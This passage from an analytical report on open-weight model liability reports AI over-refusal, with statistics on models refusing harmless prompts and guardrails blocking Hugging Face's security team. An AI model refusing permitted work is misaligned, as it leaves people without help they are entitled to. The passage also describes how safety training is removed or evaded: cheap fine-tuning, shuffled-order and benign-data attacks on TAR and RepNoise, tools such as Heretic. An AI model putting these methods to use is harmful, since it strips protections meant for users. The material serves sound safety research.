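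| All others | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 2.70 |

The values of m are almost equal, so the other manufacturers as a group had a fix on at least one device about as often as Google did, but they failed to get the fixes to most of their customers. Google's phones did better because Google sent the updates itself, though even its phones were exposed most of the time.

Thomas and colleagues concluded that manufacturers were the main bottleneck in getting new versions of Android onto devices. Owners contributed less to the delay. Once a new version appeared on a particular model, half of the devices of that model had it within 30 days, whereas a new version of Android took 350 days to reach half of all devices. Google was sometimes slow too. Android includes a lot of open-source software written by others, and a new release of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, took 137 days on average to get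 into a version of Android.

A manufacturer could get away with this because buyers could not tell which phones would receive updates. Thomas and colleagues compare this to a used-car market in which only the seller knows which cars are bad. In such a market, careful manufacturers have trouble charging more for their care, while careless ones can still sell phones because of the Android name.

### Who was blamed for Stagefright

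In July 2015 the security firm Zimperium announced flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that plays video and audio. An attacker could take over some phones by sending a video message, even before the owner opened it. Zimperium estimated that 950 million devices were vulnerable.

Google had accepted fixes from Zimperium's researcher before the announcement, but most owners could not get them yet. The headlines were about Google's product, Android, although much of the criticism in the articles was aimed at manufacturers and operators. In May 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies, including Google, Samsung and Apple, to explain how they handled security updates, and the Federal Communications Commission put similar questions to mobile operators.

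Google began publishing monthly security bulletins in August 2015, and phones started to show the date of their latest security patch. Buyers could check this date, but some manufacturers' dates were wrong. In 2018 the German firm Security Research Labs examined the software of about 1,200 phones and found that many lacked fixes their date implied they had. Phones from Google, Samsung and Sony were missing at most one fix on average, while those from TCL and ZTE were missing four or more. Google replied that some phones might be safe without a particular fix, for example because the manufacturer had removed the vulnerable feature.

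Google also made updates easier, then required them. Project Treble, introduced with Android 8 in 2017, separated the code written for a phone's chips from the rest of Android, so that a manufacturer could update one without reworking the other. In 2018 The Verge reported on a contract that required at least four security updates in a popular phone's first year and some updates in its second. A manufacturer that didn't comply could have trouble getting future phones approved.

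New versions spread faster after this. By Google's figures, Android 8 was on 8.9% of devices just before its successor came out in 2018. Android 9 was on 22.6% at the same stage in 2019, though more than three-quarters of devices still ran an older version. The figures cover new versions, not security fixes, and they don't separate the effect of Treble from the effect of the contracts.

Stagefright is good evidence that a developer may invest in the safety of products it does not make when they carry its name. Some of the flaws were in Google's code, so it deserved part of the blame, but the work on updates was mostly a response to other companies' slowness. Google could insist on that work because the manufacturers needed its approval.

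### BADBOX

Many cheap TV boxes use the open code without Google's approval. In 2023 researchers reported that some arrived with malware already installed, in a scheme they named BADBOX. One infected box, the T95, had a four-star rating on Amazon, which listed it as an "Android 10.0 TV Box". Next TV's *Google* points out that the listing did not distinguish between the open code and Android TV, the version that Google licenses to its partners. Android Central's *Google warns about unofficial Android TV boxes* reports that some boxes of this kind even came with unlicensed copies of the Play Store.

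Google said the infected TV boxes were not its devices. A spokesperson told Tom's Guide, for *Thousands of Android TV boxes infected with dangerous malware linked to fraud*, that the boxes were not "Play Protect certified", Google's label for devices that have passed its tests. Google therefore had no test results for them. That was true, but the article's headline still called them Android TV boxes.

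The scheme soon returned on a larger scale. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) announced a lawsuit over a network of more than 10 million infected devices. It called them "uncertified devices" running open-source software that "lacks Google's security protections". The US District Court for the Southern District of New York had already granted an injunction. Its *Preliminary Injunction Order* found that the criminals were damaging Google's reputation by "falsely associating" Google and Android with their fraud.

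This is a rare case of a court recognising that a derivative can harm the reputation of whoever made the original. The finding deserves limited weight because the 25 defendants were unidentified and probably nobody argued their side. The court also did not quantify the damage to Google's reputation. Google had a more direct reason to sue, since the infected boxes were being used to defraud its advertising network. The court accepted that the association was false, but noted in its order that Google created the open-source project and still helps oversee it.

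Google relied on laws against hacking and racketeering, not on its trademark. Fernhill could use the same laws if somebody put a virus in a derivative of Fern, but probably not if NightOwl only gave bad medical advice.

The lawsuit did not end the problem. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) reports that a new version was producing about 40 billion fraudulent ad requests a day at its peak. The article's headline still used the word "Android" after three years of Google's explanations.

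### When an approved manufacturer installs malware

In November 2026 Google had to deal with Videostrong, a Chinese maker of Android TV boxes that Google could not describe as an outsider. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) accused the company of deliberately building a backdoor into its products and selling criminals access to them. More than 1.3 million boxes were infected.

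Google requires manufacturers to pass security and compatibility tests, but Videostrong evaded them by loading the malware only after a customer first switched on the box, as Krebs (2026) explains in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*. Google says it has since closed this gap. It also took legal action against the servers that controlled the boxes, cut ties with Videostrong, and banned it from making devices with Google's apps preinstalled.

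The press was gentler with Google over BADBOX than one might expect, given that Google's tests had failed and it had found the malware in many models over several years. Simons (2026), in *A major Android TV box maker just got busted by Google*, presents Google as the enforcer, and Krebs credits it and its partners with dismantling the network. It probably helped that Google broke the news itself and could announce a punishment in the same statement. A base model developer that discovers a malicious derivative can also break the news, but it has much less to withdraw from the derivative's maker as punishment.

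### Amazon's Fire devices

Amazon also built its own system, Fire OS, from the open code. It sells Fire tablets and TV devices under its own name, with its own app store. Somebody with a faulty Fire tablet will complain to Amazon, and may not know that Google was involved. Amazon put its own valuable reputation behind the product, whereas the makers of the infected boxes had hardly any reputation to lose and used Android's. Cursor did something similar to Amazon when it released Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi.

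Amazon wanted other companies to make Fire OS devices too, but six of the largest manufacturers refused. They told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their anti-fragmentation agreements with Google. Google argued in court that Fire OS had failed for other reasons, including the lack of the Play Store. The General Court accepted that this was possible, but thought some of those reasons also resulted from Google's commercial policy.

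If the agreements were meant to protect Google's reputation, they were therefore aimed at the wrong devices. They obstructed a fork whose owner would have taken most of the blame for its faults. They did nothing about the uncertified boxes, whose makers had not needed Google's permission, and they did not stop Videostrong from acting dishonestly.

### The European competition case

The European Commission decided in July 2018 that Google had abused its dominant position and fined it €4.34 billion. The anti-fragmentation terms were one part of the case, and the rest was mainly about how Google got its search engine and browser onto phones. In 2022 the General Court annulled a part about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026, so the fine stands (CJEU, *Google Android*, 2026).

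The Commission objected that a manufacturer who wanted Google's apps on some devices could not sell an incompatible Android fork on any others. It never objected to compatibility rules for the devices that carried the apps. According to the General Court, Google's internal documents showed that the company had designed the terms partly to deprive such forks of a market.

Google defended the terms partly by arguing that it needed to protect its reputation. The General Court replied that Google could do this by stopping incompatible devices from using the names "Google" and "Android", which would restrict competition much less. Google said this would not prevent confusion, but the court found that Google had offered no detailed evidence. The CJEU did not reopen the question, because it hears appeals only on points of law.

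The BADBOX boxes now provide some of that evidence. Reserving a name for approved products does not stop an Amazon seller from writing "Android" in a listing or a reporter from using it in a headline. But the boxes are a poor argument for the anti-fragmentation agreements, which would not have prevented the confusion either. The court was right about the contracts, but it probably overestimated how well trademarks protect the name.

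Google also complained that other companies would profit from technology it had paid for. The General Court answered that this followed from Google's own choice to publish the code. An open-weight developer would presumably get the same answer.

### What an open-weight developer has

| What Google has | What Google does with it | What an open-weight developer has |
|---|---|---|
| A trademark | Reserves "Android" for compatible devices | A name it could reserve in the same way, though Meta's Llama licence requires derivatives to use it |
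| Apps that manufacturers need | Refuses them to devices that fail its tests | Usually nothing comparable, because the weights work without it |
| Certification | Tests devices before licensing its apps | No standard safety test that fine-tuners have to pass |
| Updates | Publishes monthly fixes and requires manufacturers to pass them on | New versions, which nobody has to adopt |

Google's apps matter most, because manufacturers accept the tests and update rules to get them. A Samsung phone without the Play Store would be much harder to sell. If Fernhill trademarked "Fern" and allowed only derivatives that passed a safety test to use the name, the freelancer who made NightOwl could skip the test, choose another name, and lose very little.

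Fernhill might persuade a larger firm such as Tandem to accept a safety test by making it a condition of benefits like early access to Fernhill's next model or help from its engineers. This would be legally safer than Google's agreements as long as the test applied only to products that used Fern's name or Fernhill's services. If Fernhill became dominant and required its partners to avoid all unapproved derivatives, it would repeat the conduct Google was fined for. In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) expect the ruling to make such cases easier to bring.

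The test would also be harder to write for a chatbot than for a phone. Google can specify how a phone should respond to an app, yet it concedes that its tests miss things. Nobody can list every way of asking a chatbot about sleeping pills. A fine-tuner could also pass the test and then upload different weights, much as Videostrong waited until its boxes were in people's homes.

Even a good certification scheme might not make the base model safer. When BADBOX was reported, Google could say that the boxes were uncertified and that the open code lacked its protections. Google does publish security fixes for that code, but it reserves Play Protect, its malware scanner, for certified devices. Tom's Guide's *Over 1 million Android devices infected with password-stealing, pre-installed botnet malware* reports that Google cannot disinfect the others. Fernhill could do the same by putting its best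 safeguards into its online service and a few certified derivatives. If NightOwl then hurt somebody, Fernhill would have an excuse, so it would have less reason to make the open weights safe in the first place.

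## Can safety training be made hard to remove?

Fernhill has nothing like Google's Play Store to make fine-tuners accept its fixes. If it wants modified versions of Fern to stay cautious, it has to build that caution into Fern's weights so that it survives when other people alter them. If no developer can do that, blaming Fernhill for harm done by modified versions gives it no reason to do the safety work.

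### Why refusals are easy to remove

A chat model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Refusal training comes later, is far shorter, and leaves what the model knows about poisons or break-ins in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that such late training usually adds only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

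Removing safety training costs very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that compromised models' safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, and found that it could still keep its scores on tests such as a hard science exam. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models take serious computing power and expertise to fine-tune. But once one person has done it and shared the modified model, everyone else can download it.

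The freelancer who made NightOwl was not trying to remove any safeguards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between stopping ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident and stopping determined attackers from removing them on purpose. Most research has gone into stopping attackers, which is much harder. Preventing accidental removal may matter just as much for Fernhill's reputation, since most fine-tuners are not attackers.

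### Training against simulated attacks

One defence is for the developer to attack its own model during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It works like this:

1. Take a finished chat model and apply an ordinary safeguard that suppresses some dangerous knowledge.
2. Fine-tune a copy on dangerous material, as an attacker would. The simulated attacks last 64 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.
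3. Measure how much dangerous ability the attacked copy has regained.
4. Adjust the original so that the same attack would regain less, while keeping its ordinary abilities.
5. Repeat with other attacks. The main experiments used 750 rounds.

In mathematical terms, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[H(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × R(θ)

H is a penalty for harmful ability, calculated after each simulated attack, and E means the average over all the attacks. R is a penalty for losing ordinary ability. It rises if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text, or if its internal activity on that text moves away from the original. The two λs set how much each penalty counts, and for biology the first was four times the second. Without R, the developer could get a perfect result by replacing the weights with random numbers, which would remove the model's ordinary abilities along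 with its harmful ones.

The choice of H mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next words, than by making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When they maximized the errors, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

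The tests of TAR used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Random guessing scores 25%. The figures after attack are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Dangerous-topic score, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
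|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

With every other safeguard tested, the attacked model recovered to above 60% on biology, so TAR looked like a real advance. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and few businesses would build on a model that had lost that much.

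TAR was less effective at protecting refusals, which are closer to what NightOwl lost. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues checked this claim and a similar one for RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack each defence was supposed to withstand, but changed small details of the test.

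Small changes to the tests made TAR look much weaker. The original tests had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each of three attacks five times. In the most successful run of each attack, the model's biology score rose above 60%, not far from its score with no defence. The original paper had reported two of those attacks as complete failures. An early release of the TAR model also scored above 45% without any attack when the researchers put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format. A later release fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

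None of this required much ingenuity, and a real attacker whose first attempt failed would surely try again.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the protected models on harmless data. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. TAR's biology score largely recovered after training on text outside the material its developers had meant it to forget. That text didn't contain the missing biology facts, so the model must have still had them. This is a problem for Fernhill, because the freelancer used harmless data.

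The way Tamirisa and colleagues reported their results also made TAR look stronger than it was. They averaged over all the attacks, and in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. One of the original attacks had already largely broken the defence, but the average didn't show this, and an attacker needs only one method that works. In the revised TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues thank several of the critics for discussions and claim resistance to "hundreds" of fine-tuning steps.

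Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have not confirmed any defence added after pretraining to withstand more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Longer-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A later paper, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, reports that attacks needing little compute and no training raised the success rate against recent defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also later, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of a defence, because people who run a model themselves may be able to bypass the defence without changing the model's weights.

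### Leaving the dangerous material out

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer might do better to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some with text related to biological weapons and some without. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion word fragments.

There is too much text for people to read, so a filter screens it in two stages. The first searches each document for words on a list, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 specialist biology documents. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these words, which clears more than 90% of documents with very little computation. In the second stage, a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checks the remaining documents and selects which to remove. Running both stages took less than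 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had caught, about one document in twelve. Much of this was harmless, but the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million word fragments of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, though it did in models protected by circuit breaking, a later-stage defence that scrambles how a model processes harmful text.

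Filtering does have a serious weakness. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered about as well as an unfiltered one, and many chatbots can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document may not need the model's help. This is partly true, but experts are better than novices at finding and using documents, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether large models are too. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

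They also tried teaching a model false biology by training it on specialist documents that another model had rewritten to include errors. This often made the filtered models score higher on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even wrong biology made them more familiar with the subject.

The experiment doesn't show whether filtering works on the models people use. The models tested were small, had no chat training, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The tests were also multiple-choice. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, although the researchers removed the ones that models could guess.

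OpenAI got less promising results with a much larger model, gpt-oss. The company filtered harmful material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a private OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The most likely explanation is that half of a very large amount of biology text is still plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove nearly all of the relevant text. Larger models may also need stricter filtering, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

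Mistakes in filtering are also expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until training is over, and must then either release the model anyway or start again. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

### Which harms filtering could prevent

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Two other teams had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. Those teams suggested that a model has to learn what bad behaviour is to avoid it. A rare laboratory technique is different, because a model trained on no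 text about it will have difficulty working it out. Some scientific knowledge may be too narrow to filter out, though. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering niche topics did not produce lasting safeguards.

Hacking lies somewhere in between. A developer can remove guides to breaking into computers, as Moonshot has since tried to do, but a good programmer can work out a lot from knowing how software fails, and a useful coding model needs that knowledge. Filtering looks hopeless for persuasion, because the skill that lets a model write a sympathetic letter also lets it write a convincing scam. To prevent this, a developer would have to filter out most advertising, political writing and fiction.

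Filtering sexual images out of the training data makes misuse harder but probably doesn't prevent it for long, because such images are easy to find. Good data on biological weapons may not be as easy to find.

Filtering would not have helped the man who took sleeping pills after wine, because Fern needs information about sleeping pills to be useful on the subject. NightOwl lost the tendency to send people to a pharmacist, and no one has shown how to make a tendency like that survive modification.

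Filtering out weapons biology, the technique that works best, does little about the kinds of incidents that have embarrassed anyone so far. It would not have changed what Chai's chatbot told Pierre, or stopped Yannic Kilcher's bots or the PLA's researchers. It protects against a rare catastrophe, and concern for their reputation gives all but the largest developers only a weak motive to prevent one.

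### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that cannot stop people from modifying its model can at least find out how dangerous the modified versions would be. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI did this by modifying the model as an attacker would.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars, who still could not train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. That budget is generous, since the model's whole training run would have cost about $4.2 million at an invented but plausible price of $2 per GPU-hour. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

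OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to what it calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would let people do significantly more than they already could with open models.

In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than o3, a private OpenAI model, on one of the company's tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the modified model was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Like o3, the modified model failed every exercise in a simulated computer network unless it had hints.

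OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after this training. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the modified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI handled this much better than other developers had. EleutherAI and Meta had also argued that withholding a model would prevent little, but OpenAI measured how much it would prevent. It also took advice from outside experts and published the recommendations it had rejected. Still, OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it both designed the tests and made the decision.

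The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give its competitors' models the same dangerous training. But other limits could make gpt-oss look safer than it was, since the researchers had relatively little specialist data and did not try adding back the biology documents they had filtered out.

Judging each model against those already available has a more basic problem. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, the danger can grow without limit while each release looks harmless. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 showed that their hacking results are already out of date as a guide to open models.

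Worst-case testing doesn't make a model safer. If gpt-oss had failed, more refusal training would not have helped. OpenAI would have had to filter the training data more strictly and retrain, or keep the weights private. But the test does give a careful developer evidence that it took care, which may affect how much it is blamed if a derivative later causes harm.

### Can anyone measure durability?

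Casper and colleagues say that with enough data and training, anyone can undo any model's safeguards. Durability is therefore a matter of how hard the safeguards are to remove, and researchers have no agreed way to measure this. They count training steps, the amount of training text, computing time or human effort, and these measures can give very different impressions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 training steps the filtered models withstood cost only about $200. The post also says that no rigorous study has examined how the cost changes as models get larger.

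O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing for such attacks is cheap, but think good data may be the real obstacle. The dataset for their own attacks and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues are not sure how much of an obstacle the need for good data is, though it would matter most for amateurs.

Tests also cover only the attacks that testers think of, and a safeguard that resists those may fail against others, as the TAR episode showed. Most studies look only at fine-tuning, although people also routinely merge and quantise models for innocent reasons, and both can weaken safeguards. Newer tools make tests easier to compare. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after, and turns the record into a single score. A developer could use it to tell a safeguard that fails immediately from one that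 fails slowly.

Few developers publish anything about tamper resistance that could be compared across models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for sixteen prominent open models or model families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Stable Diffusion. None of it mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of the model after tampering. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no public sign that leading developers rigorously test their open models with the safeguards removed.

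A hospital that wanted a base model with lasting safeguards would therefore have trouble telling which one to choose, much as Android buyers could not tell which phones would get updates. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to game the evaluations with superficial safeguards. They also say that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards.

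Qi and colleagues recommend making narrower claims. They cite a safe rating which certifies that an expert with common burglary tools needs at least 15 minutes to get in. The buyer knows how much protection the safe offers, even though it can still be opened. Fernhill could fine-tune Fern on twenty popular chat datasets and publish how often each resulting model's answers still include advice to call a pharmacist. This would not stop a determined attacker, but the freelancer could have read the results before making NightOwl.

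## Does demand for uncensored models reward weak safeguards?

If Fernhill published figures on how well Fern's caution survives fine-tuning, people who want a model with no caution would read them too. Fine-tuners have already made thousands of such models. If these fine-tuners prefer base models whose safeguards are easy to remove, a developer with durable safeguards will lose their business to a less careful rival. In the formula for Fernhill's decision, K is the value of that lost business, so far set at an invented $5 million.

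### Refusing harmless requests

Part of the demand for uncensored models comes from a fault called over-refusal. Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program, because the request contains the word "kill". Llama 2's chat models became known for over-refusal in 2023. XSTest, a benchmark from the same year, measures it by pairing safe prompts with similarly worded unsafe ones.

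*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on XSTest and three other benchmarks, with language models judging the answers. Llama 3 8B refused to help with a website for "debatable content" about freedom of speech. When a prompt only stated that its writer was proud to be Jewish, the model replied that it could not say anything discriminatory. The table gives results from OR-Bench, which combines harmless prompts that look unsafe with some harmful ones.

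| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rates of refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones were almost uncorrelated. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, and Qwen did well on both. So a developer can cut over-refusal without letting more harmful requests through. However, the judges agreed less about which answers were harmful than about which were refusals. Meta does not seem to have done this in the generations tested. On another benchmark, Llama 2 7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6%.

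The DeepSeek model in the table is presumably a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. If so, it is a derivative that is much less cautious than the Qwen model above it, though nobody set out to make it uncensored.

Newer benchmarks often combine both errors in one score. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which covers models that accept audio, including Gemini 3 Flash, uses

score = 2TS / (T + S)

where T is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and S is the share of harmless ones it does not refuse. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. With T at 90% and S at 60%, the score is 0.72.

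The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), from the American company Nous Research, uses a blunter test, with 166 prompts of kinds that leading models usually refuse. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals, though for a few subjects, such as suicide, Nous counts a refusal as a success. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6, GPT-5 11.3, Llama 3.1 405B 21.7 and xAI's Grok 4 51.3. Hermes 4, which Nous makes by fine-tuning other developers' models, scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode. Some of the prompts probably deserve a refusal, so a low score doesn't prove that a model refuses too much. Nous was also evaluating its own model.

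Developers can also train models not to refuse harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that, on harmless prompts, rewards a model for answering helpfully and for not refusing. The researchers grade responses for refusal on a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, where the model scolds the user or rejects even safe requests on the same subject.

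Over-refusal hindered Hugging Face's response to the AI cyberattack of July 2026. The attack involved what the company called "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026). The Stack reports that guardrails on leading American models blocked the company's security team because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, ran it on the company's own computers, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 traces of the attack.

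Z.ai got excellent publicity because its competitors were stricter. But that strictness may have come from the filters American companies run around their online services, which don't apply to an open model run at home. The episode is therefore better evidence that developers benefit from publishing weights than that they benefit from weak safety training.

### Who makes uncensored models, and why

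Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, for January 2024 to early March 2026. It used a language model to classify the models and did not check the results against human judgement.

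At least 1,055 accounts made the original uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Output rose from about 89 originals a month to 338 after November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic made them much easier to produce.

Downloads are a better measure of demand, and the figures are less striking. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 uncensored or probably uncensored models with a total of 43.1 million recorded downloads. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one uncensored model had over 19 million downloads, but that was Mistral 7B, a raw model that Mistral had released without safeguards. People who downloaded it may have had no interest in avoiding refusals.

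Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, called an uncensored model just "an answering machine". He objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone may ask. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he compares AI to a search engine and says criminal use is a consequence of AI being a tool. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

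Other people have more practical reasons. Security researchers need to study attacks, and police may want to simulate one. A crime novelist may want a murderer who stays in character. Many users want sexual role-play. Lin and colleagues cite one such service with more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, commissioned an uncensored version of one of Mistral's.

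10a Labs also examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document processing made up 16% each. It classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud and malware, or to exploit the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. People who publish their code may not be typical of everyone who builds with uncensored models, since a careful fraudster would keep the code private.

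George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, was less torn than Arditi. He told Stokel-Walker that uncensored models were "certainly problematic". Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries most about the encouragement these models can give. He told NPR that some respond to a plan for a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which could draw a lonely person further into the plan.

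Hunter's observation is a good reply to Weidmann, because a search engine does not congratulate users for making a bomb. Weidmann's complaint about who sets the rules is harder to answer, particularly when the rules are political.

### R1 1776

DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions or gave the official position on some subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer such questions.

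R1 1776 was a better model for a student writing about modern China. The refusals that Perplexity removed had protected the Chinese government from embarrassment and had nothing to do with weapons or fraud. R1 1776 also drew attention to a fault in the base model, so in this case Perplexity looked more responsible than the base model's developer.

Studies of uncensored models can blur this difference. Sokhansanj gave 20 modified models 50 prompts and found that they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. But some of the prompts tested whether models followed Chinese rules on matters such as social stability. A frank answer to one of those could count as a safety failure, just like instructions for a scam.

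Tamper resistance has the same drawback. If DeepSeek had made all of R1's refusals durable, Perplexity could not have removed the political ones. A customer who chooses a model with durable safeguards has to trust the developer's judgement about what the model should refuse, and an American company might not trust a developer in China to decide that.

### Which base models do people uncensor?

10a Labs concludes that fine-tuners choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used, and the same is probably true of Llama. The 10a Labs figures imply that Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of uncensored models and copies, even though the Llama models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested refused harmless requests far more often than the Qwen ones. If fine-tuners looked for weak safeguards, Qwen should be more popular with them than Llama.

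Uncensored models are also a small part of the Qwen family. There were about 3,750 of them when Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. If each person building on Qwen made one model, only about 3% were doing it to remove refusals.

Microsoft's Phi models are the best evidence that the difficulty of removing safeguards affects which models people uncensor. Sokhansanj found that Phi's share of uncensored models fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suspects that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove, perhaps because its training for reasoning embeds them more deeply, but the study did not measure this difficulty. Phi may also have become less popular with fine-tuners in general.

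Even if Sokhansanj is right, Phi's decline would not necessarily hurt Microsoft. Microsoft sells software to banks and hospitals, so it probably doesn't need the people who wanted an uncensored Phi.

A more basic problem with this evidence is that most base models are evidently easy to uncensor. One account used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. Users' choices among such models can't show how much they would avoid one that was hard to uncensor. Stability AI's filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 did lose users to its predecessor, but it had other faults that may have contributed.

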